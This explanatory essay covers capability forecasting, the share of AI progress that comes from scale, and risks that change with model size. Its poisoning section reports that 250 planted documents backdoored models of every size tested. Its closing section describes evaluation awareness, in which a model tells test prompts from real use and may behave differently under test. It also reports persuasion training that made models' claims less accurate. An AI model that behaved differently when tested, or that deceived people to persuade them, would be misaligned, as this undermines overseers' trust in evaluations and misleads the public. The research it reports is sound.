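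"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" claims less than its reputation suggests. It accepts that large models may have emergent abilities and argues only that some of the reported ones were artefacts of how they were measured.

### Harms that depend on every step

Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the result could perhaps put to rest the worry about unpredictable models with emergent capabilities. For a regulator, that conclusion is premature. An attacker breaking into a computer network needs to find a flaw, exploit it, avoid detection and reach the valuable data, and gains little from doing only most of this correctly. The all-or-nothing metric that exaggerates progress in arithmetic may therefore be the right one for measuring danger. Snell, Wallace and colleagues make the same objection in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*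 (2024).

If a harmful task has 50 necessary steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task in 0.5% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in about 60%. The model goes from nearly useless to dangerous even though its accuracy on each step improves modestly and steadily.

Real tasks differ from this calculation, mostly in ways that make models dangerous sooner. If a model notices and repairs half of its mistakes, its accuracy per step rises from 90% to 95%, and its success rate rises from 0.5% to nearly 8%. A skilled person can also take over the steps at which the model is weakest. Where a failed attempt sets an attacker back little, as in many cyberattacks, the attacker can try again, and a thousand attempts at a 0.5% success rate produce about five successes. A low success rate offers more protection in biology, where a failed attempt may waste weeks of laboratory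 work.

The metric argument suggests a possible way to get early warning of dangerous abilities. If evaluators can break a dangerous task into steps and measure each one, they may see progress well before any model completes the whole task. But they must choose the steps before they know which abilities a future model will have. Schaeffer's group had an advantage that regulators lack, because it could look for smoother ways to score abilities that had already appeared.

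### Thresholds in pretraining loss

Some thresholds remain even with better metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models from scratch, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, with the same mixture of text and nearly the same design. They tested the models on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese and plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of size.

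Models that had reached the same loss performed about equally well, whether they were small models that had read more text or large ones that had read less. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of maths word problems, every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2 (a perplexity of about 9).

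Du and colleagues checked the exam questions with two smoother metrics. The probability that the model gave to the right option showed the same threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, is better when lower. It improved before the threshold, but they argue that this improvement didn't reflect knowledge of the answers. On a question with four options, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% averages 1.5, while a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The second is better calibrated, but neither picks the right option more often than chance. Only a score below 0.75 is evidence of knowledge, and the models reached that only after passing the threshold.

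This is good evidence that some thresholds are real, at least for these tests. The question format does not seem to explain them, because scores on a reading test with a similar format improved smoothly from the beginning. Du and colleagues suspect that the cause is the tests' difficulty. Loss depends on the text and on how a developer divides it into tokens, so a regulator could not apply the 2.2 threshold to another company's model. Scores also rose gradually, rather than leaping, once the models had passed the threshold.

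The shared curve matters more than the threshold for the question of scale alone. Adding parameters or training text lowers the loss, and Du's group found no sign that parameters had any effect beyond that. Someone watching only for very large models would have missed a small one that reached the same loss by training on more text.

### What deserves the name "emergence"?

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly under one metric but gradually under a finer one. Researchers have not settled this, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the sudden appearance of abilities as contested.

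Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think the dispute has been about the wrong thing. Like McKenzie, they think a surprise or a jump in ability is not enough for emergence in the sense used by scientists who study complex systems. In the standard example, an engineer can predict how water flows from its pressure and total mass, without following any of its molecules. A language model would likewise show emergence only if its network had organised itself around a few simpler internal variables that explained what it could do.

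Krakauer and colleagues compare a sudden improvement to a computer program that does nothing until someone adds its last component. The program then starts working, but nobody would call the result emergent. To tell whether a model's sudden improvement is emergent or more like the program's, researchers have to look inside the network. Krakauer and colleagues find some suggestive evidence of emergence from such work, including a study in which a model's loss dropped as it acquired an internal representation of grammar, but they consider the evidence so far incomplete.

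Their definition suits science better than regulation. A regulator has to deal with a model that can suddenly write working malware, whether or not its network has reorganised. Still, if researchers could identify the internal changes that produce an ability, they might be able to watch for those changes during training, which would be more useful than a better definition.

### Why test scores are harder to predict than loss

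Forecasters cannot predict a model's abilities from its loss, even though loss is predictable and better loss brings better abilities. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced where the connection breaks down in multiple-choice tests. Using five families of openly available models and 12 sets of questions, they followed the calculation of each score from the model's raw probabilities to the final mark.

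They first measured the probability that a model gives to the right answer out of everything it might write. On a test of school science, this probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When they considered only the answer options given and rescaled those probabilities to add up to one, only about 40% of the questions showed such a close relationship. Converting the probabilities into right or wrong marks weakened the correlation further.

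Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it depends on how a model divides probability among the wrong options. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 40% will answer correctly if it splits the other 60% evenly among three wrong options, but incorrectly if it puts all 60% on one of them. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probability of each wrong answer will change with scale, as well as that of the right answer, and these changes do not cancel out over many questions.

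This finding complicates the mirage argument. Schaeffer's group made jumps disappear in 2023 by using the Brier score, but in 2024 the larger group found that this score did not restore predictability, because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. A forecaster therefore cannot necessarily extend a smooth curve. The 2024 paper also cites work in which average scores over dozens of tests followed clearer trends than scores on single tasks. But a regulator worried about biological weapons needs a forecast for one ability, so an average over dozens will not help much.

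### Forecasts from smaller models

Once some models can do a task, forecasters can extend the trend to much larger models. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. Forecasters have no trend to extend when every existing model still scores no better than chance, which is the problem Snell and colleagues worked on.

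They relied on fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task. A model that fails at the task when prompted may succeed after fine-tuning, and more examples bring success to weaker models. They described performance as flat until a certain loss and rising in a straight line afterwards:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's pretraining loss, E is the loss at which improvement begins, A is the steepness of the rise and B is the score from guessing. The group fine-tuned small models on different numbers of examples and found how E changed as the number shrank. They then extrapolated that pattern to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict how low the loss must fall before a model can do the task without fine-tuning.

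They fitted the pattern to models with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. The method worked on all four tasks they tried, but only over a short range. They could predict when improvement would start from models trained with 4.3 times less compute on the MMLU exam questions and 3.9 times less on maths word problems. The figure was 1.9 on a test of common sense and 2.3 on a test of grammar.

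If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a forecast that reaches 4.3 times ahead in compute gives about eleven months' warning, and one that reaches 1.9 times ahead gives less than five. A legislature that needed two years to pass a law would want a forecast that reached 25 times ahead. The real warning would probably be shorter, because developers also improve their methods.

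Snell and colleagues also tried a harder case, a set of programming problems on which Meta's Llama 2 models scored close to zero. They predicted that models of this type would begin to succeed at around 325 billion parameters, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this, since Meta never trained a Llama 2 model that large.

The method has a further drawback for dangerous abilities, because a forecaster must already suspect the ability and have examples of it to train on. Testing for skill with pathogens this way would mean deliberately making a model better at it. The experiments also suggest a risk with open-weight models. If fine-tuning lets a weaker model do what otherwise takes a stronger one, anyone who can fine-tune such a model may get an ability from it that prompting does not yet reveal.

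In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues proposed observational scaling laws, which use the published scores of dozens of existing models from different developers instead of training new ones. They found that a few underlying factors explained most of the differences between models, and that several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves along those factors. This approach is cheap, and outsiders can use it. However, the models differ in data and method as well as scale, so it is better suited to forecasting than to finding out what scale alone does.

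Recent work has made forecasters more careful but has not given them a general way to predict performance on tasks. Nicholas Lourie and colleagues re-examined published scaling results in 2025 and found that task performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) likewise describes scaling laws for tasks as much noisier than those for loss, partly because training after pretraining can change a model's scores substantially without any change in its pretraining compute. It estimates the upper boundary of what models with a given amount of compute achieve after such training, rather than predicting one score for each model. This estimate is more useful to a regulator, because the most capable model matters more than the typical one.

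*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) looks for measurements that can stand in for the final score. Forecasts have succeeded for some tasks, so it now looks too pessimistic to take the 2022 definition of emergence as evidence against forecasting altogether, as the paper notes many people did. But these successes are mostly on existing tests with known right answers, and often on existing models.

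### What a regulator could have known

A regulator in 2020 who had seen the smaller versions of GPT-3 could have predicted the largest version's loss quite accurately. A test that counted correct digits would have shown that addition was improving. But the regulator could not have reliably predicted from either measure whether the largest model would get 20% or 80% of sums right, and would have had almost no evidence about tasks on which every smaller version did no better than chance. Snell's method, which came four years later, might have helped with a few such tasks.

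Training and testing the model would have answered some of those questions without a forecast, but not all of them, because testers find only what they look for. Wei and colleagues list several ways of prompting GPT-3 to reason in steps, which researchers published in 2022, two years after the model itself. People discovered that it could do more than they had thought, without any change to its parameters. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3. Because the underlying system was general-purpose, players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any subject.

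Developers may therefore discover dangerous abilities only after release, even without sudden jumps. An ability can grow smoothly and still surprise people because nobody measured it, or because it became useful only when the last weak step in a task improved. This gives governments a reason to require tests of finished models before release and to repeat them as users find new techniques. It is weaker evidence that size itself makes models unpredictable, since better data, fine-tuning and a new way of writing prompts have all revealed or created abilities in models no larger than their predecessors.

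## How much of the recent progress comes from scale alone?

Between model generations, developers usually increase training compute, improve the algorithms and training text, do more reinforcement learning, and let the model reason longer before it answers. Each of these changes can make a model more capable, but only the increase in training compute is growth in scale.

Pretraining loss helps to separate these causes. It falls when a developer adds compute or gets more from the same compute through better algorithms or data, but it does not reflect changes made after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI says that letting a model write out its reasoning does not lower perplexity either, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026).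 So if two models have the same loss but different abilities, the difference probably comes from work done after pretraining. If their losses differ, the cause could be compute, algorithms or data, and other evidence is needed to tell which.

### Effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Researchers measure it against an older method. If a new method needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a loss for which the old one needed 4 × 10^24, it is four times as efficient. Effective compute combines compute and efficiency in one number:

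effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

This is the compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with the older method. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP. In 2026 it trains a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and improved algorithms. From the scaling curve of its 2025 algorithms, the company works out that they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to do as well. The new algorithms are therefore about 3.3 times as efficient:

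(3 × 10^25) × 3.3 ≈ 10^26 FLOP

Training compute tripled and effective compute rose tenfold, so compute and algorithms seem to have contributed about equally.

But the answer depends on the scale at which the company measures efficiency. Suppose it also trains a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 FLOP, and finds that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match it. At that scale, the new algorithms are only 2.5 times as efficient. The remaining factor of four came when the company tripled its compute.

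| Order of the two changes | Gain from better algorithms | Gain from more compute |
|---|---|---|
| More compute first | 3.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Better algorithms first | 2.5-fold | 4-fold |

Both rows describe the same two models, and the factors in each multiply to about ten. On a logarithmic scale, which suits causes that multiply together, compute accounts for 48% of the gain in the first row and 60% in the second. Neither row is more correct. They differ only because the new algorithms in this example work better at larger scale.

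### Do better algorithms depend on scale?

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) treated efficiency gains as the same at every scale. It used more than 200 published evaluations from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year. The paper also tested versions of its statistical model in which newer methods made loss fall more steeply as models grew, but found the effect negligible. It concluded that better algorithms had mattered a great deal, but growth in compute had mattered more.

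Those numbers give a first estimate of the share due to scale. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows 2.8-fold, effective compute grows 14-fold. On a logarithmic scale, training compute accounts for about 60% of that growth.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) challenged the assumption behind this estimate. Earlier work implied that algorithms had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. But when the researchers tested individual innovations in small models, and used published estimates for those they had not tested, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. Experiments at several scales explained much of the discrepancy. The advantage of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, over the LSTM, an older design, grew as compute increased. Better algorithms improved efficiency by a factor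 of tens of thousands for frontier developers, while the gains for builders of small models were closer to the rate at which chips improved.

If this is right, much of what the 2024 paper counted as algorithmic progress happened only because developers were also building larger models. Scale also affects which algorithms they discover. An innovation that helps only large models looks unimpressive in a small experiment, so a laboratory may have to use a lot of compute before it can tell how useful the innovation is. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that limits on compute, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

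This is the best evidence that compute matters more than a simple accounting implies. It doesn't show that compute alone is enough, since a company that had spent the same money on ever larger LSTMs would have made far less progress.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effect of better data from that of other improvements. They trained small models using different combinations of training recipes and public text collections representing the years 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 FLOP, the improvement in data over those six years had the same effect as a 12-fold increase in compute. The improvement in the models themselves, including their design and training methods, had the same effect as a 3.7-fold increase.

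The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent of each other, so together they come to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. That is well below the 2.8-fold of the 2024 estimate, as one would expect if many gains appear only at scale. (Patel and Han's largest runs used less than a millionth of the compute behind Llama 3.1 405B.)

Patel and Han warn against concluding that research on models mattered little. Much of that research made larger training runs possible by preventing numerical breakdowns and working around limits on memory and bandwidth between chips. They also suspect that careful selection of text matters less for a large model, which has room to absorb mediocre text. Their 12-fold figure for data may therefore not apply to frontier models.

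### OpenAI's loss from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra

Those estimates rest on public models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures that November. It also proposed perplexity as a measure that developers could use to compare models and set shared safety standards. The figures cover models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, plus one internal model. They measure how well each base model (the model as it is after pretraining) predicts a fixed set of OpenAI's source code that it had not seen in training.

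GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In perplexity terms, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 is equivalent to choosing among 2.1 equally likely tokens instead of 2.7. These values are low partly because code is more predictable than ordinary prose.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Ganguli's group had described this difficulty four years earlier.

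METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the published figures. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The ratio could be from four to ten depending on how one fits the trend, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

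The slow earlier rate is an average over an uneven period. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that it changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a lower loss. The steady fall resumed with GPT-5.3. So "seven times faster" compares 2026 with a period in which OpenAI's base models had nearly stopped improving by this measure.

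The 2020 scaling law gives a rough estimate of the effective compute behind these rates. By that law, lowering loss from 0.90 by 0.022 takes about 1.6 times the effective compute, and lowering it by 0.156 takes about 45 times. The true multiples are probably larger, because the law ignores the part of the loss that nothing can remove. One year of fivefold growth in training compute would therefore not have been enough to produce the 2026 rate. Unless the measurement is misleading, OpenAI must have improved its methods, made an unusually large jump in compute, or both.

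### Why did loss fall faster in 2026?

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, offers a fairly mundane explanation for the recent progress. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Over those two years, the company had also acquired more computing capacity than it could use well in pretraining. Once it solved its pretraining problems, it could apply the accumulated research and then scale up several times in quick succession.

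This account fits the long plateau and the timing of the break. gw does not claim that it is definitely true, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for omitting it. Anthropic's figures give it some support. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear, perhaps partly because Anthropic's loss had already been falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Each company tests its models on its own data, so one can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their levels.

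If gw is right, some of the 2026 fall comes from delayed growth in scale and some from better methods. The published figures do not include training compute, so they are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggests that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI tests its models on code, and developers have emphasised code more in training recent models. If a model improved more at predicting code than at anything else, the curve would exaggerate its progress. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small.

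A change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens could also distort the loss figures. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how long the tokens are. If a new scheme merges two tokens that each had a loss of 0.5, the combined token has a loss of 1.0, though the model predicts the text as well as before. OpenAI adopted a new scheme with GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. If they do not, some of the apparent plateau after GPT-4 may be an artifact of the new scheme. But OpenAI made the switch in 2024, so it would not explain a fall that began in 2026.

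Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* partly tests Ord's concern. Ivanov calculated the perplexity of 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, on web text and on a mixture of other data, all newer than the models' training data. The three measures correlated strongly, and choosing one over another hardly changed the results. Code is therefore less likely to be a badly misleading yardstick in general. OpenAI's particular test set could still be misleading, since perplexities on individual sets of text did not always agree so closely.

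Training compute figures for the same models would settle much of this question, but outsiders have very few of them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, is five times that amount. This suggests that a company can compete at the frontier without setting records for compute. But McCandlish gave no total for any single model. The exceptions could be Anthropic's largest and most capable models, and nobody outside the company can match a particular Claude model's compute to its loss.

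### Models with similar loss and different abilities

Anthropic published its own loss curve in December 2026, in the article by Kaplan, its chief science officer, who had led OpenAI's work on scaling laws in 2020. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it misses much of what makes models capable. The evidence was a comparison between loss and AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the article, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

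| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier advances 16.6 points a year, so the gap equals about sixteen months of progress. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gap to reinforcement learning.

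GPT-4.5 is the closest example in the table to a test of scale, because OpenAI made it larger without training it to reason at length. It has the lowest loss of the four models and scores 10 points more than GPT-4o, but 12 points less than o3. The test is not clean, because OpenAI also changed its methods between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Still, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning seem to have added about twice as much as better pretraining.

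Anthropic's models show a smaller difference in the same direction. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have similar losses and score 130, 133 and 140. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also the only one of the three that could reason at length before answering.

These comparisons limit what one can infer from the experiments by Du's group. Models with the same loss performed about equally well in those experiments, but the group tested them straight after pretraining. Once developers began to do very different amounts of work after pretraining, loss no longer reliably indicated which of two models was more capable.

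The effects of reinforcement learning and inference compute are harder to separate, because reinforcement learning taught models such as o1 and o3 to reason at length. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months, at about the time capabilities began to improve faster. Progress accelerated on three of the four measures it examined. The exception was based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

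According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the ECI grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The length of tasks that AI models can complete, as measured by METR, also began growing about 40% faster in 2024. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models was nearly flat throughout this period, so better pretraining cannot be the main reason for their progress.

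The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the speed-up that year came from OpenAI's models and that Anthropic's showed none. Anthropic had its own roughly twofold speed-up in late 2025 and has since taken the lead. Many people attribute this second speed-up to AI systems that help with research. nostalgebraist asks whether it might instead be the same change as OpenAI's, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, reaching Anthropic later. The data are sparse, but if a new method had spread from one company to the other, we would expect each to speed up once, by a similar amount and at a different time, as they did.

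In 2026 the pattern reversed. OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly, but neither the ECI nor METR's capability index showed a matching break in trend. METR suggested an explanation in a research note that December, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ both in the quality of their pretraining and in how well they use additional output tokens. Using tokens better can raise test scores while loss hardly changes. On this view, better reasoning drove the scores of OpenAI's models in 2024 and 2025, and better pretraining has contributed more since. METR offers this as a hypothesis, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its full reports.

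Some of the gains from reinforcement learning may also be a one-off. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that developers started with very little reinforcement learning compute, so they could increase it much faster than their total compute. Once it roughly matches pretraining compute, as it may already have done for Grok 4, it can grow only as fast as the total. The commenter estimates that the whole effect would bring the longer trend forward by less than a year.

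The same concern applies to inference, because companies cannot keep raising the cost of an answer indefinitely. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the view stated in its title. A reader suggested checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can complete. If it does, progress is coming from ever larger amounts of inference.

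### What share belongs to scale?

Ivanov studied 19 models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted an equation that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and the perplexity of its base model. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so by this rough calculation, about 52% of their improvement came from something other than better pretraining (95% interval: 35% to 75%).

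The remaining 48% or so comes from lower loss, which itself comes from compute, algorithms and data. If compute accounts for 60% of the growth in effective compute, as the 2024 estimate implies, more pretraining compute explains a little under 30% of the progress.

This figure is only an illustration and could be too high or too low. It applies an estimate for 2012 to 2023 to models from 2025 and 2026, and Ivanov doubts whether the results carry over to the leading closed models. The calculation also counts all reinforcement learning as something other than scale. Introducing reinforcement learning was a change of method, but when a developer later runs the same procedure with ten times the training compute, the added gain comes from scale. Public data do not show how large that gain is.

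The share of progress that comes from scale also varies by period. From 2012 to 2023, growth in compute probably contributed more than better algorithms did, and many of those algorithms helped little at small scale. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, most of OpenAI's progress came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Since early 2026, better pretraining has contributed more at OpenAI, but it is unknown how much of that improvement came from compute and how much from better methods.

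More data would narrow these estimates but would not produce a single correct percentage. The causes multiply each other's effects, so scale has no separate share of the gain, just as width has no separate share of a rectangle's area. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model its knowledge, later training as letting it use that knowledge, and the surrounding software as letting it apply the knowledge to a task. Pachocki goes further and describes the other techniques as mostly harnessing intelligence that pretraining has created. If so, the reinforcement learning that raised the score from GPT-4o's 127 to o3's 149 would have achieved much less on a model the size of GPT-2.

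If compute had not grown since 2020, developers would have lacked the direct gains from larger models, many of the algorithms that help only at scale, and probably much of the benefit of reinforcement learning. If compute had grown but methods had stayed as they were in 2020, developers would have had larger versions of GPT-3 that predicted text better but had never been trained to reason through a problem or carry out a long task.

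## Which risks change when a model gets bigger?

Leading developers change compute and methods together, so the best evidence on how size affects a risk comes from smaller experiments. Researchers train or collect models of several sizes, treat them as similarly as possible, and compare how often a problem occurs. Most of these experiments include no model above 70 billion parameters, well below the size of the largest models in use.

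### Memorised text

Language models can reproduce parts of their training text word for word, including people's phone numbers and passages from copyrighted books. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measures how this varies with model size. The researchers used GPT-Neo, a family of open-weight models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the same 825 gigabytes of text. They gave each model the beginning of a passage from that text and counted the passage as memorised if the model's most likely continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly.

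Each tenfold increase in model size raised the share of sampled passages that the model had memorised by 19 percentage points. The sample deliberately included many passages that appeared repeatedly in the training text, so the trend is more informative than the percentages themselves. Even so, the researchers estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of its training text, or about 8 gigabytes.

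Larger models complete more passages from their training data mostly because they have memorised more of it, rather than because they are better at guessing how a passage continues. Carlini's group tested this by giving passages from GPT-Neo's training data to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on different text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, mostly predictable ones such as number sequences, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

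Model size was only one cause of memorisation. Models memorised a passage more often if it appeared many times in the training text, and longer prompts drew out more of what they had memorised. The largest model completed 33% of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt, so an auditor who tried only short prompts would have missed about half of the memorised passages that the longer prompts revealed. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that removing duplicate passages before training can cut memorisation by up to a factor of ten and makes the model better at predicting text.

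*Shared Path* (2025) compared how much text models memorised in different languages. The languages with the most memorised text in small models generally had the most in larger ones too, with correlations of at least 0.71. A regulator could therefore use inexpensive tests on small models to decide which languages to check first in a large one.

The 19-point figure probably does not apply to current products, since developers now prepare training text differently and often filter their models' output. But the type of harm is the same at every model size. Privacy and copyright law already deal with unauthorised copying, so lawmakers could respond by adjusting how much testing they require. They might also need to extend these laws to give outside auditors access to training text. Carlini's group concluded that a proper audit probably requires prompting a model with that text, which outside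 auditors can do only if the developer lets them see it.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can plant documents on the web, hoping that a developer will train a model on them and that the model will misbehave as a result. Researchers used to assume that the attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training text. If so, size would offer some protection, because a larger model normally trains on more clean text.

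Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters to test whether larger models take more documents to poison. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If the attack had required a fixed percentage of the training data, poisoning the largest models would have taken more than 5,000 documents.

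The result is strong for this range because the group trained the models from scratch and repeated each run three times. But the planted behaviour was only to produce nonsense. Nobody has shown that the number stays constant for subtler sabotage, or for a model like Llama 3.1 405B, about thirty times larger than the largest in the experiment.

The finding matters to regulators mainly because it shows how percentage limits can fail. Suppose a rule required 99.99% of training text to be clean. A developer with 260 billion tokens, the amount used for the largest models in the experiment, could comply and still let in about 60 times as much poisoned text as the researchers needed. A better rule would set an absolute limit or require developers to trace where their text came from. An absolute limit would be an adjustment to the percentage rule, while tracing would extend the supply-chain checks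 that other industries already carry out. Growth in training data may still increase the danger indirectly, because a developer who collects text from more places gives attackers more opportunities to plant poisoned text.

### Political persuasion

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment with about 26,000 US adults that compared political messages written by 24 language models. The open-weight models had all received the same training in following instructions, so the comparison is a reasonable test of size. Reading one message from a model of average size moved people's opinions by 5.8 percentage points on average.

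Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains soon became small. A model with 7 billion parameters did about as well as GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, then among the best available. The best-fitting curve implied that a model with 3 trillion parameters would move opinion by less than one point more than a model with 300 billion. The likely reason is that small models often failed to write a coherent message on the right topic. The leading models already did that every time, so extra size could not make their messages more coherent or relevant.

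Model size increases persuasion more in conversation, though other factors increase it more than size does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, in which models argued with people about political issues. The models' training compute spanned four orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase in compute made models about 1.6 points more persuasive, or 1.8 points among models that the researchers had given identical chat training. Training compute is currently growing about fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 17 months.

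By comparison, two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. By the study's estimate, getting that gain from scale would take about 160 times as much compute. The researchers also used a second model to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies from a small Llama model (8 billion parameters) at each turn. This raised the Llama model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. A law that covered only very large models would not apply to a tool like this.

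Among the models with identical chat training, larger ones made fewer false claims, while persuasion training reduced accuracy. Accuracy also fell when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, which made it more persuasive. Under that instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

Leading models now also persuade better than human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with elite debaters and professional canvassers. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers. In a separate test, people could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, they gave 21 pence more after talking to the AI and 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser.

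The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from how much information it could deliver. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to a human's message length and typing speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. After a typical gap of ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

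This experiment compared AI with people, not large models with small ones, so it does not show that size produced the advantage. Lawmakers could extend rules on political advertising and fundraising to cover chatbots. Some rules have worked only because persuading people one at a time required paid staff. Cheap chatbots might eventually strain those rules, much as cheap location records strained the rule in *Carpenter*. But that effect would depend on price, and small models are cheaper to run than large ones.

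### Recognising a test

Developers test a model before release by giving it artificial tasks. If the model can tell these tasks from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, it may behave differently during the test, which would make the results misleading.

Researchers measure how well a model separates test prompts from prompts taken from real use. They usually report the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test prompt as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

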